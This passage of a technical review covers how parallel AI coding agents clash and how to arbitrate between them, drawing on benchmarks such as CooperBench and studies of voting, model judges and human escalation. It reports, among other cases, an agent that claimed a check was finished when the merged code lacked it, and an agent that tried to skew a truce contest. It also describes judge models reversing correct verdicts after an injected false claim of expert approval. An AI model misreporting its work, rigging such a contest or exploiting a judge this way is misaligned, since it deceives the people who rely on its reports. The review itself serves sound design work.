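The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 30%, but the counts behind this table give 46%. Models that were better at coding did not reliably lose less. MiniMax-M2 ranked in the middle as a single agent but had the largest relative drop. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

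To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand:

- In 42%, an agent acted as if its partner's work did not exist, although the partner had clearly described it.
- In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One promised a check at specific lines and later reported it finished, but the merged code did not contain it.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

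Fifty runs are too few to be confident of this ranking, but they do show that agents don't always act on their partners' messages. The average success rate was about the same without the messaging tool (17.6%) as with it (17.1%), even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. With most models, the messages did reduce merge conflicts.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination, which settles who edits which lines, from semantic coordination, which settles what the code should do. The agents were much better at spatial coordination. In one task, two agents extended a function that groups items in a list. One was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different values, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about line numbers and files. The first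 agent correctly planned to leave case sensitivity off by default. The second reported that it was on by default, and neither noticed the mismatch.

A clean merge can hide such problems. In another run, one agent added functions to a file while its partner rewrote the surrounding class. The branches merged without conflict, but the first agent's functions had disappeared. As *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out, such faults appear only once the branches are merged, so the tests for both features need to run on the merged code.

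CooperBench originally tested models from 2025, but the penalty has also appeared with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Relic* (2026) compared several arrangements of agents using that model on 47 of the benchmark's pairs. A single agent succeeded on 26, and two agents working in the ordinary way succeeded on 13. Two agents using the Relic coordination system, with no permanent leader, succeeded on 28. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that two agents did better than one, but the result shows that they need not do worse.

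### Cognition's argument against parallel agents

In June 2025, Walden Yan, co-founder and chief product officer of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a later session in which Yan explained the reasoning. An agent's choices depend on everything in its context, but a subagent receives only what the main agent passes on, so details get lost. Its actions also reflect unstated decisions, such as which style or programming interface to use. Subagents working in parallel can't see each other's decisions, so these may conflict.

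Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds a background that looks like a Super Mario game, and another draws a bird that seems to come from a different game. Each part is reasonable on its own, but they do not fit together. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the argument, explains that giving both subagents the original request is not enough. By the time the main agent divides the work, it has already learned things and made choices that affect what the request means.

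Yan therefore recommended running agents in sequence and giving each one the full record of what the earlier agents had seen and done. Sharing the full record among agents working in parallel helps less, because they still can't see decisions the others are making at that moment. Running agents in sequence takes longer than running them in parallel, and the record keeps growing. If each of five agents adds 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), the fifth starts with 200,000 tokens of other agents' history. Yan acknowledged that the history of a long task can exceed what a model can handle. Cognition trained a separate model to compress the history, but a summary can still omit important details.

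The CooperBench results support the claim that splitting work between agents hurts performance, since a single agent with both requests did much better than a pair. *WideSWE* (2026) provides similar evidence from 120 tasks that require coordinated changes across several code repositories. Working on the repositories independently recovered some changes that agents had otherwise missed, but did not raise overall success. Working on them jointly gave agents useful information from related repositories.

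Neither study tests Yan's full recommendation, because neither compares agents that share complete records with agents that don't. Taking turns does not by itself pass on the full record. In Mediratta and colleagues' serial runs, the second agent starts from the first one's finished code, which shows what the first agent did but not always why.

Other critics questioned how far Yan's argument extends. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* compared his essay with an Anthropic post about a multi-agent research system and found that the two had much in common. It argued that multi-agent systems are easier to build when the agents mainly read than when they mainly write. Yan had already accepted a version of this, noting that Claude Code limited its subagents to reading tasks such as searching files. Read-only agents can still return contradictory findings, but a single agent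 decides how to act on them.

Cognition has since changed its position. In April 2026, it wrote that the landscape was different and that it had introduced several multi-agent processes in Devin (Cognition, 2026). According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), these include separate agents for writing and reviewing code, but writes stay "single-threaded", meaning that only one agent changes the code at a time. Cognition's *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* goes further, describing a coordinating Devin that divides a large task among several others, which work in parallel on separate virtual machines, and then resolves any conflicts between them. Cognition says it does this because a single agent loses focus as its context fills up. Yan's original objection still applies, since the workers can make incompatible choices before the coordinator sees them. The coordinator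 has to detect those choices, and CooperBench shows that code can merge cleanly and still contain some of them.

### Preventing clashes before and during a run

An operator can address all three kinds of clash with four steps:

1. Check the instructions against one another before launch. For everything that more than one agent may change, list the final state that each instruction requires. For the migration experiment, the list would contain one backend and three languages. Include standing orders, such as a rule to delete unused code, and instructions given to other people's agents. If no result can satisfy them all, the people responsible must change at least one.
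2. Tell each agent who else is at work. The briefing should name the other agents' tasks, the people who assigned them, what each agent may change and how to contact it.
3. Make agents state their assumptions before they start writing, and have the agents affected confirm them. The statement should cover defaults, argument order, return types and units as well as files and line numbers. For the grouping function, it would include "case sensitivity is off by default", which the orchestrator can test after merging.
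4. Set a condition for stopping to ask. An agent could have to stop when another agent has undone the same change twice, when it can finish only by removing someone else's work, or when two readings of its instructions would lead to different actions. It should then save its work, leave the other agents' work and access alone, and notify a named person.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The case for checking instructions is mainly logical, since agents cannot satisfy orders that exclude one another. Anthropic's experiment shows what can happen without the check, but it had no comparison group in which someone resolved the contradiction first. Checking a small team takes little work, since ten agents form 45 pairs and only those that can change the same things need a closer look.

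Indirect evidence supports telling agents about one another. In Anthropic's runs, agents reached a truce once they understood that the others had conflicting orders, so knowing this from the start might have kept them from interpreting each other's actions as hostile. But CooperBench agents knew they had a partner and could talk to it, and they still did much worse than one agent alone.

The evidence for stating assumptions is more direct, but mixed. In CooperBench, runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had a merge conflict rate of 29.4%, compared with 51.5% for the others. This correlation may partly reflect easier tasks or better agents, although the reduction was significant in seven of eight difficulty groups. Semantic failures remained common even though the benchmark's instructions already told agents to share their approach early and give exact line numbers. Khatua and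 colleagues suggest, but did not test, having agents paste the exact function signatures they have agreed on, so that a partner can check a promise without seeing the other agent's copy of the code. *Claim Plane* (2026) has agents declare their intended changes, which a fixed program checks before any writing begins. It reports more reliable results in a study of 30 pairs of tasks, each repeated with three random seeds.

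A stopping rule matters because agents often do not stop on their own. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that agents with fixed roles tended to continue their assigned work when instructions were ambiguous or conditions changed. They performed worst when the task was moderately ambiguous. They could follow clear instructions and adapt to very vague ones, but when instructions were partial, their adaptations conflicted with their assigned roles. Yan also wrote that agents in 2025 lacked the skill of knowing when to ask a person. None of these studies compares teams with and without an explicit stopping rule, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

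An agent should stop to ask a question when the chance of a clash, multiplied by the time needed to repair it, exceeds the time spent waiting for an answer. If a question delays the work by ten minutes and a clash would take three hours to repair, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a clash is above about 6%. Agents may misjudge that chance, so the orchestrator should count observable events, such as repeated reversals of the same change, and pause the agents itself.

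## Deciding which action takes effect

When two agents' actions cannot both go ahead, an arbiter decides which one does. The arbiter can be a program, a model or a person. Without one, agents have to improvise, as the Mythos 5 agents did when they settled their truce with a contest that one of them tried to skew. If the operator sets the decision rule before any dispute, agents have less room to improvise or skew the result.

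### From proposal to commit

Arbitration works only if agents cannot write to the shared state directly. They propose changes, and the arbiter carries them out. One round can run as follows:

1. The orchestrator gives all agents the same snapshot of the shared state.
2. Each agent submits a proposal that names the action, its target, the versions it relied on and the effects it expects.
3. The arbiter checks each proposal on its own against rules that must always hold, such as "no agent may delete another agent's branch".
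4. It groups the remaining proposals by the item they would change, and checks whether each group can take effect together.
5. If a group cannot, a decision rule picks the winners.
6. The arbiter applies the winning changes. It sends each losing agent the reason for the rejection, the current state and the actions still open to it.

Rounds cost time. If the arbiter collects proposals for 30 seconds and they arrive evenly, the average proposal waits 15 seconds.

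Builders can easily overlook step 4 because every proposal has already passed a check by then. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four users requested places, in every possible order, in a resource with room for one to four. An older version of the paper's software compared each request only with the snapshot and overbooked the resource in all 72 cases with too few places. Two versions that took the other requests into account did not overbook it in any of the 96 cases.

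The reason given in step 6 lets the agent correct itself. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent cancelling a reservation tried to skip a required check. The guard program blocked the call and returned an error listing the available actions, and the agent then followed the correct path. Retries need a limit, or an agent could resubmit bad proposals forever. The system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) allows a fixed number of revisions and checks only write calls and hand-offs to a person, so reads go through without delay.

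The kind of check used in step 3 can strongly affect the outcome. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant in which agents propose operator actions after equipment faults. Without agents, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. When the small model Llama 3.2 3B proposed the actions and the only check was whether the command could run, 13 scenarios ended in a stop. Adding fixed rules cut this to 7, but adding a language model as judge raised it to 15. Twenty scenarios are too few to show that the judge was worse than no further check, but the gap between 7 and 15 is large. With three other models, 5 to 8 scenarios ended in a stop under each check.

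### Seven decision rules

| Rule | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| First to arrive | simple, and nobody waits for a round to close | favours fast agents; timing changes the result |
| Fixed priority | predictable; urgent work can go first | low-ranked agents may never get a turn |
| Random choice | no agent has a standing advantage | ignores importance; some agents wait a long time |
| Reject all parties | never picks the wrong winner | the item stays unused, and the clash can recur |
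| Voting | draws on several judgements | voters often share the same errors |
| Model as judge | can weigh reasons given in plain language | irrelevant cues can change the verdict |
| Person | can change the instructions and take responsibility | slow, with limited attention |

Suppose two test servers are free. Agents A and B need one each, and agent C needs both for a release test. Each request could be granted on its own, but together they need four servers. The requests arrive in the order C, A, B.

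- First to arrive: C gets both servers. If A's request had arrived first, A and B would have got one each.
- Fixed priority, with A before B before C: A and B get the servers, and C waits for as long as they keep asking.
- Random choice: the arbiter draws an order. C succeeds only if its name comes first, a one-in-three chance. If the same requests return every round, there is a 13% chance that C loses five times in a row.
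- Reject all parties: both servers stay idle. If the agents resubmit the same requests, they are in a livelock.
- Voting: if each agent votes for its own interest, A and B outvote C every time, however urgent the release is.
- Model or person: either could take into account that the release is due tonight, or ask C to test on one server at a time.

Serving A and B satisfies the most requests, but serving C may be worth more, so the operator has to decide what the rule should maximise. Raising an agent's priority each time it loses keeps it from waiting forever, as it could under fixed priority.

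### The action-settlement audit

Chen and colleagues measured how much the rule matters in a grid world where each cell holds one agent. Scripted agents followed the shortest path to their goals, so differences between the results came from the rule and not from the agents' skill. The audit compared five rules:

- Joint rejection: all agents that want the same cell stay where they are.
- Sequential: the arbiter commits moves one at a time, checking each against the updated positions.
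- Fixed ID: the agent with the highest fixed priority wins.
- Random tickets: the arbiter draws a new priority order before looking at who answered first.
- Rotating slots: the priority order shifts by one place at each time step, or tick.

To test for order effects, the researchers first set up eight situations with six agents each and processed the proposals in all 720 possible orders under every rule, for a total of 28,800 trials. Under four of the rules, the order made no difference to the agents' final positions as long as the tickets or slots stayed the same. Sequential commitment produced up to four different outcomes when agents competed for a cell, and six when they moved in a line. In a line, each agent needs the cell that the agent ahead is about to leave, so if the arbiter processes the last agent first, that cell is still occupied and the move fails.

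The second test consisted of 2,160 longer episodes of up to 24 ticks. In the doorway task, agents had to pass through a narrow gap. In the hub task, each had to visit a shared central cell and return home. The table shows the results for the most crowded version of each task in the standard layout, with 24 episodes for each rule. A long wait means at least eight failed attempts in a row.

| Rule | Doorway: agents at goal | Doorway: agents with a long wait | Hub: agents at goal | Line: mean ticks to goal |
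|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | 31% | 69% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Sequential | 90% | 4% | 100% | 5.2 |
| Fixed ID | 92% | 8% | 100% | 3.2 |
| Random tickets | 90% | 7% | 100% | 3.2 |
| Rotating slots | 89% | 8% | 100% | 3.2 |

Joint rejection passed the order test but blocked nearly all progress. In the hub task, the agents kept trying to enter the centre together, and none finished. The share of agents that got through the doorway was 59 percentage points higher with random tickets than with joint rejection (95% interval: 50 to 68). The other four rules' doorway scores were too close to rank.

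The researchers also used a separate program to check every move the arbiter allowed in the longer episodes, and it found no broken rules, such as two agents in one cell. To find the most moves that could be made together, they tried every subset of the proposals in 120 random situations, which gave a total of 495. Random tickets allowed 488, fixed ID and rotating slots 487 each, joint rejection 465 and sequential commitment 451. The priority rules fell short of the maximum because they never reconsider a winner. If the winning agent's move turns out to be blocked, the runner-up still doesn't get the cell.

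None of this proves that any rule is fair in the long run. Random tickets gave each of four agents between 224 and 273 wins in 1,000 draws, yet 7% of agents in the doorway task still had a long wait.

In a final test, the researchers rebuilt the complete state from the arbiter's log at all 156 checkpoints and detected all 1,332 deliberate corruptions. Detecting every corruption required a separately stored record of the final state, because without one, a log that ended early at a complete step passed every check. An operator who may need to investigate a dispute should therefore keep this record where the agents cannot edit it.

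### How the rule can distort an experiment

In the doorway task, about a third of the agents reach their goals under joint rejection and nine in ten do under random tickets, even though the agents are the same. A paper that used the task to study cooperation and reported only the first result might conclude that the agents cooperate badly.

A first-to-arrive rule can distort comparisons between models in the same way. If one model answers in five seconds and another in nine, the faster one wins most contested items. It may look like the better planner or negotiator, even if its proposals are no better. Researchers can guard against this by reporting which rule they used, counting how often agents requested the same item, and repeating some runs under a different rule.

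The rule has no such effect if agents never compete. Chen and colleagues examined 30 archived runs with language-model agents. Only 150 of the 5,379 proposals were moves, and no two agents made valid proposals to enter the same cell, so switching between the five rules changed no positions. The audit shows that the rule can change an experiment's result, but not that it has done so in published studies of language-model agents. Chen and colleagues have not completed a balanced comparison of the rules with such agents.

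### Scoring the evidence

Agents also compete over facts. If two agents record different port numbers for the same database, the arbiter needs to know which number is right, and a random draw won't help. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe an arbiter that uses no language model. It first rejects claims with invalid signatures or fields that agents may not set. It then freezes any item whose value keeps switching, locks the item and gives each claim a score:

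Ψ = (*R* + *C* + *T*) / 3

*R* measures recency and halves every 24 hours by default. *C* depends on the evidence and its relevance, and is at most 0.90 for a database record, 0.85 for a tool's output and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported claim. *T* is the agent's record of being right in that subject and starts at 0.5. The agent's stated confidence doesn't count. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, the arbiter keeps both claims and marks the conflict unresolved.

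Suppose agent A read the port number from a tool 24 hours ago, and agent B has just asserted a different one without evidence. With neutral trust in both agents, A scores (0.5 + 0.85 + 0.5)/3 = 0.62 and B scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60. The arbiter selects neither, whereas a rule that accepts the latest write would accept B's guess.

On a synthetic test, this arbiter overwrote a correct value in 12.7% of the cases it decided, compared with 23.3% for the latest-write rule. But it decided only 58% of cases, while the latest-write rule decided 97%. If undecided cases count as errors, the arbiter was right 40% of the time and the latest-write rule 57%. The arbiter therefore suits systems where a wrong overwrite does much more harm than a delay.

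If the rule leaves a conflict undecided, the existing value stays active until someone resolves it. In close calls, the value that arrived first therefore takes effect. When Jlassi and colleagues submitted the same claims concurrently, no claims were lost, but the active claim varied between runs.

### What a vote can and cannot settle

Anthropic tested voting by having four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all the agents shared favoured the worse option, while facts held only by individual agents showed that the other was better. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

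Four agents voting by coin toss, with three votes needed for a majority, would choose correctly in 31% of episodes. Most models did about as well as this or worse, even though the agents together had all the information they needed.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found the same weakness in 15 earlier models on 65 tasks. In one task, agents choose where to evacuate people. Everyone knows that West City has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Larger groups did worse. Agents could use the private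 facts once somebody mentioned them, but they didn't ask what the others knew. Giving them a simple, structured way to communicate helped substantially.

A vote is also weaker than the number of voters suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models. In their simplest model, each voter is right with probability *p*, and the voters' errors have correlation *ρ*. As the committee grows without limit, its error rate under majority voting approaches

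Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of around 0.6. With voters who are right 80% of the time, even an infinite committee would then be wrong in about 14% of cases. Three votes from the same model were almost worthless as a group, since their typical correlation was close to 1.

The number of approvals required matters too. Take five reviewers who each approve 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones. If their errors were independent, the results would be:

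| Approvals required | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.1% |

Correlated errors weaken the protection at both ends of this table. An operator should require more approvals when accepting a bad change does more harm than rejecting a good one. In Li and Hai's data, choosing the threshold by weighing these harms reduced the expected loss by 13% compared with majority voting, and accounting for correlations reduced it by another 3%.

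Agents should vote on a specific proposal rather than each write a solution and count how many match. *DIANOIA* (2026) points out that correct programs can differ in their text, so the correct answers split the vote. Voting on five independent samples improved results on one coding benchmark by only 2 percentage points.

### Voting or consensus

Under a consensus rule, agents revise a shared answer until enough of them agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared three consensus rules with four voting rules using the small model Llama 3 8B. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks.

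The first figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages widely varying gaps of 26.4, 13.1 and 0.2 points on three datasets. The largest gap arose partly because the small model failed to follow the instructions under consensus, a problem that disappeared with a larger version. Approval voting, in which agents may support any number of answers, ended without a decision in 59% of cases because agents tended to approve every answer.

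*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in 264 legal questions. Consensus did better than voting with two models of around 30 billion parameters, but worse than voting with two models of 8 billion. Yet the strongest model did at least as well alone as in either kind of group, and the weakest did better alone.

Both studies found that longer discussion tended to lower accuracy, while adding agents helped slightly. Kaesberg and colleagues also gained 7.4% by having agents draft their answers independently and then see only one another's solutions, without discussion. Together with the hidden-fact results, this suggests having agents first list the facts they hold, then each write down a preference before seeing how the others would vote. Neither study tested this exact sequence, and both used questions with known answers, not rival claims on a shared resource.

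### A model as judge

A model can compare reasons that a fixed rule cannot process. Anthropic, for instance, used a separate arbiter agent to decide whether the software vulnerabilities reported by 45 other agents were new and valid. But a model judge with tools can still reach the wrong verdict after establishing the facts correctly.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models acting as judges the tools to check whether an agent had completed its task. They then added one false sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In 67–75% of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten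 correct verdicts. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it.

An agent that writes "the security team has approved this" in its proposal could influence an arbiter in the same way, whether or not it means to mislead. In the experiments, statements that something was true had much more effect than requests to check it. The orchestrator should remove other parties' verdicts from proposals or turn them into questions for the arbiter to check.

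Presentation can also affect a judge model's verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that four of five older models strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content, while the order of the answers had little effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) confirmed that order has little effect on five newer models, but emotional wording, citations and padding still changed their verdicts. A fixed form for proposals, with short factual fields, leaves agents less room to influence the judge in these ways.

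Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, compared with $1.50 for a typical new language-model judge, and take a sixth of the time. But the order of the answers influenced all eight typed models, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities cancels the order effect at twice the cost, but doesn't correct for tone.

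Models also rarely decline to decide. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) examined how models respond to conflicting instructions of equal authority. In one scoring, 47% of responses followed one instruction over the other, 29% compromised, 22% dealt with the two separately and 2% refused. An arbiter's instructions should therefore allow "cannot decide" as a normal answer and specify who receives the case next.

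### Handing the decision to a person

Zhang and colleagues would involve a person when expert agents keep disagreeing, when serious gaps in the data remain, or when a decision has major safety, legal or ethical implications. They also want a person to accept any remaining risk before an irreversible action. They give no thresholds, so the operator has to turn these conditions into events a program can detect:

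- Lasting disagreement: the agents have used up their revisions, or the judge's answer changes with the order of the proposals.
- Irreversible action: no snapshot or compensating action can restore the earlier state, for example after an email has gone out.
- High risk: the action affects patient care, payments, access rights or safety equipment.

A further reason is that none of the permitted actions would work. In the simulated plant, Vyas and Mercangöz found four cooling failures that no single action available to the agents could fix, so more retries would only have used up time.

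Zhang and colleagues list what the screen should show the person besides a button to approve or reject: the current recommendation, the open uncertainties, the evidence on both sides, the system's assumptions and the likely consequences of acting or not acting. For the test servers, the screen could read: "Recommendation: give both servers to C. Unknown: whether C can test on one server. Assumption: A and B can wait until tomorrow. If nobody decides by 17:00, C misses tonight's release."

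*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cautions against assuming that long transcripts of the agents' reasoning improve human judgement, and suggests that confidence levels and patterns of disagreement may be more useful.

The delay grows quickly as the reviewer gets busier. Suppose one person can settle 12 cases an hour, and cases arrive at random and vary in length. If *λ* cases arrive per hour, the standard queueing model gives an average of 1/(12 − *λ*) hours from arrival to decision. The average is 20 minutes at 9 cases an hour and one hour at 11. Sending slightly fewer cases to a busy reviewer can therefore shorten the wait a lot.

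The shared state keeps changing while the arbiter waits for a person's approval. If other agents change something relevant once every ten minutes on average, there is an 86% chance of at least one change during a 20-minute wait. The arbiter must repeat its checks after the person approves, and ask again if a change affects the decision. It should hold back only the contested action so the agents can continue unrelated work.

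The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. For a code merge, leaving the code unchanged usually does little harm. In the simulated plant, doing nothing led to a stop in 18 of 20 scenarios, so a system like that needs a tested emergency action as its default.

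## Dividing the work and giving agents separate copies

An arbiter has something to decide only when agents want to change the same thing. The orchestrator can avoid many of these contests by the way it divides the work. It has three methods, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Method | Prevents | Misses | Impossible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run dependent tasks in sequence | agents building on unfinished work | dependencies that nobody listed | tasks depend on one another in a circle |
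| Give each agent its own files | lost updates | stale reads, and interfaces that no agent owns | several tasks must change one file |
| Give each agent its own copy and merge later | lost updates, and half-finished edits reaching other agents | changes that merge cleanly but don't work together | nobody can copy the shared thing, such as a live service |

Most teams of coding agents need some mixture of the three.

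### Running dependent tasks in sequence

A task graph has a node for each task and an arrow from each task to every task that needs its result. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, use one in their system CAID. If *C*ₜ is the set of tasks that agents have finished and merged by round *t*, the rule for starting task *v* is

Readyₜ(*v*) ⇔ every task with an arrow to *v* is in *C*ₜ

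If an arrow had led from tidying `utils.py` to writing `main.py`, agent A would have started after agent B renamed the function, and would have imported it under its new name.

In CAID, a manager agent builds the graph for a Python library by looking at which files import which others and which files each test exercises. If two files depend on each other, it gives both to the same worker, since neither can come first.

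Working in sequence is slow. One agent needs 100 minutes to do ten tasks that take ten minutes each. If the longest chain of dependent tasks contains four of them, the work takes at least 40 minutes, however many agents share it.

A manager can also start with the wrong tasks. In one CAID run on the library minitorch, the manager assigned a worker to `autodiff.py`, which many tests depend on, and the resulting code passed 34.3% of the tests. In another run, the manager never assigned that file, and the code passed 8.7%. This poor division of the work did worse than a single agent, which passed 17.4%.

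Task graphs for language-model agents go back at least to *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which used them to fix reported bugs. One agent reproduces the bug, and others locate the faulty code, edit it and test the repair. A fixed graph specifies which agent runs next after a success or a failure, so no agent has to remember the plan. Using a version of GPT-4, CodeR solved 28.33% of the 300 problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, a record at the time.

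In a test on 50 of those problems, CodeR solved 11 (22%), while a version without the task graph and the separate agents solved 5 (10%). Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the task graph alone, but the experiment removed both features together. The six-problem gap could also be due to chance. CodeR's agents work one after another, so the result isn't evidence about clashes between concurrent agents.

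### Giving each agent its own files

If tasks don't depend on each other, the orchestrator can run them at the same time and give each agent a list of files that only it may change. The harness should reject an agent's writes to any other file, because an agent can easily overlook an instruction in the prompt. This prevents lost updates but not stale reads, since agents still read one another's files.

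Splitting a file between agents weakens the protection. When CAID rebuilt the library simpy with four workers, each worker had its own files and the result passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight workers, the manager assigned different functions in `events.py` to several of them, and the result passed 44.3%. Across Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 Python libraries that agents complete from a skeleton, average scores similarly rose between two and four workers and fell with eight.

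Some files, such as the one that initialises a Python package, are hard to divide this way because almost every task affects them. CAID's manager prepares these files before the work begins, and its workers are instructed not to commit changes to them.

Assigning files to separate agents can also leave the code that connects them unwritten. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. For an interpreter of the programming language Lua, the main agent built the core and had subagents write the nine standard libraries. The result failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed, and 69 of them needed the core's call stack, its record of which functions are running. Two of the libraries need access to the call stack, but no agent had provided it. A list of owners should therefore include the interfaces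 between files, with one agent responsible for each.

### Giving each agent its own copy

When several tasks must change the same file, each agent can work on its own copy of the project. Most coding teams do this with Git, a program that stores the successive versions of a project. A Git worktree is a separate folder of project files connected to the same history. CAID uses worktrees in the following cycle:

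1. The manager creates a worktree for each worker from the main version of the project.
2. The worker edits the files, runs the relevant tests and fixes any failures. It then makes a commit, which is a saved set of changes.
3. The manager merges the commit into the main version. Git compares the two with their last common version and combines edits to separate parts of a file.
4. If edits overlap, Git reports a conflict. The worker whose commit caused it brings the latest main version into its worktree, resolves the conflict and resubmits.
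5. The manager updates the task graph and assigns the next task.

A separate copy keeps an agent's half-finished edits away from the others, but it also keeps the agent from seeing work the others have finished. An agent that spends three hours in its worktree may be building on code that others replaced two hours ago. Short tasks and frequent updates from the main version limit this drift.

Worktrees separate only files. Two agents whose tests write to the same database can still interfere with each other, so each worktree may need its own test database.

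Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, measured how often agents' changes conflict in public projects. They tried to merge pairs of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) that had been open at the same time. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of 601 pairs by the same agent product and 41.7% of 115 pairs by different products. The two groups came from different projects, so the higher rate may not be due to mixing products.

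Many of the clashes involved whole files rather than edits to the same lines. In 26.8% of the conflicted files, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or moved, and in 15.1% both had created the same file with different contents. The number of conflicts grows quickly with the number of pending changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, so if 19.8% of pairs conflict, there would be about nine conflicting pairs.

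### What isolation added in CAID

Geng and Neubig also tested a team whose workers shared one workspace. The manager assigned them separate files and warned them not to interfere with each other. The table shows the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5. PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce the main results of research papers.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team in one workspace | Team with separate worktrees |
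|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On PaperBench, adding a manager and a second worker gave slightly worse results than a single agent when the team shared one workspace. The team did better than the single agent only when its members had separate copies. If the agents can't be isolated, it is worth testing whether a single agent does the job as well for less money.

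The sharing did less damage on Commit0-Lite, where the skeleton of each library shows which files exist and what belongs in them. On PaperBench, the manager has to design that structure from the text of a paper, so it has more trouble predicting which files each worker will need. Instructions to stay out of other agents' files seem to work better when the division between files is already clear.

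The evidence that performance fell below the single-agent level is weak. The gap is 1.7 points over 20 papers, and Geng and Neubig report no significance test for it. Scores also varied widely from paper to paper, with CAID's full system ranging from 18 points below a single agent to 36 points above. Its average advantage of 6.1 points was barely significant (*p* = 0.046, one-sided).

Teams of newer models can also outperform a single agent in a shared workspace. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, where all subagents worked in one folder, teams using three generations of OpenAI's GPT Sol models scored about 1 to 5 points higher than a single agent on randomly drawn tasks. However, the teams cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much, and a single agent with the same budget did at least as well.

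Separate copies do not guarantee faster work either. CAID took 15% longer than a single agent on PaperBench and cost about twice as much. On Commit0-Lite, it took more than twice as long and cost four times as much. Its workers ran in parallel, but the manager merged their changes one at a time.

A divided project produces something useful sooner if its parts work separately. In one of Lyu and colleagues' two benchmarks, the tests check each module of a Python library by itself. After five minutes, the team had passed 47.2% of the tests and the single agent 16.9%. In the other benchmark, the team had no early lead, because the tests run a whole program and none can pass until the modules are connected.

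### Why a clean merge can still break the code

Git's standard merge compares lines of text, not what the code does. It can therefore report a conflict when two agents add unrelated functions in the same place, or silently combine edits that interfere with each other. *MergirafSemi* (2026), which presents a merge tool that takes program structure into account, illustrates both errors.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of such interference. A program reads prices from a database. Agent A makes it faster by keeping a cache, a store of prices that the program has already looked up. A also changes the function that updates a price so that it removes the old value from the cache. Meanwhile, agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once, writing straight to the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict. Then the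 following happens:

1. The program looks up an item that costs 100 and stores the price in the cache.
2. B's function lowers the price in the database to 80, but leaves the cache alone.
3. The program looks up the item again and returns 100.

After A's change, every price update had to clear the cached value. B could not follow this rule because B's copy did not include the change.

To find such cases, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on the merged code. If *F*_A, *F*_B and *F*_AB are the sets of tests that fail in these three runs, the number of failures due to the combination is

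Δ = |*F*_AB \ (*F*_A ∪ *F*_B)|

which counts the tests that fail only after the merge. It is important to run the tests for both tasks every time. The researchers at first tested each change only on its own task's tests, so a change that broke the other task by itself looked like a merge problem.

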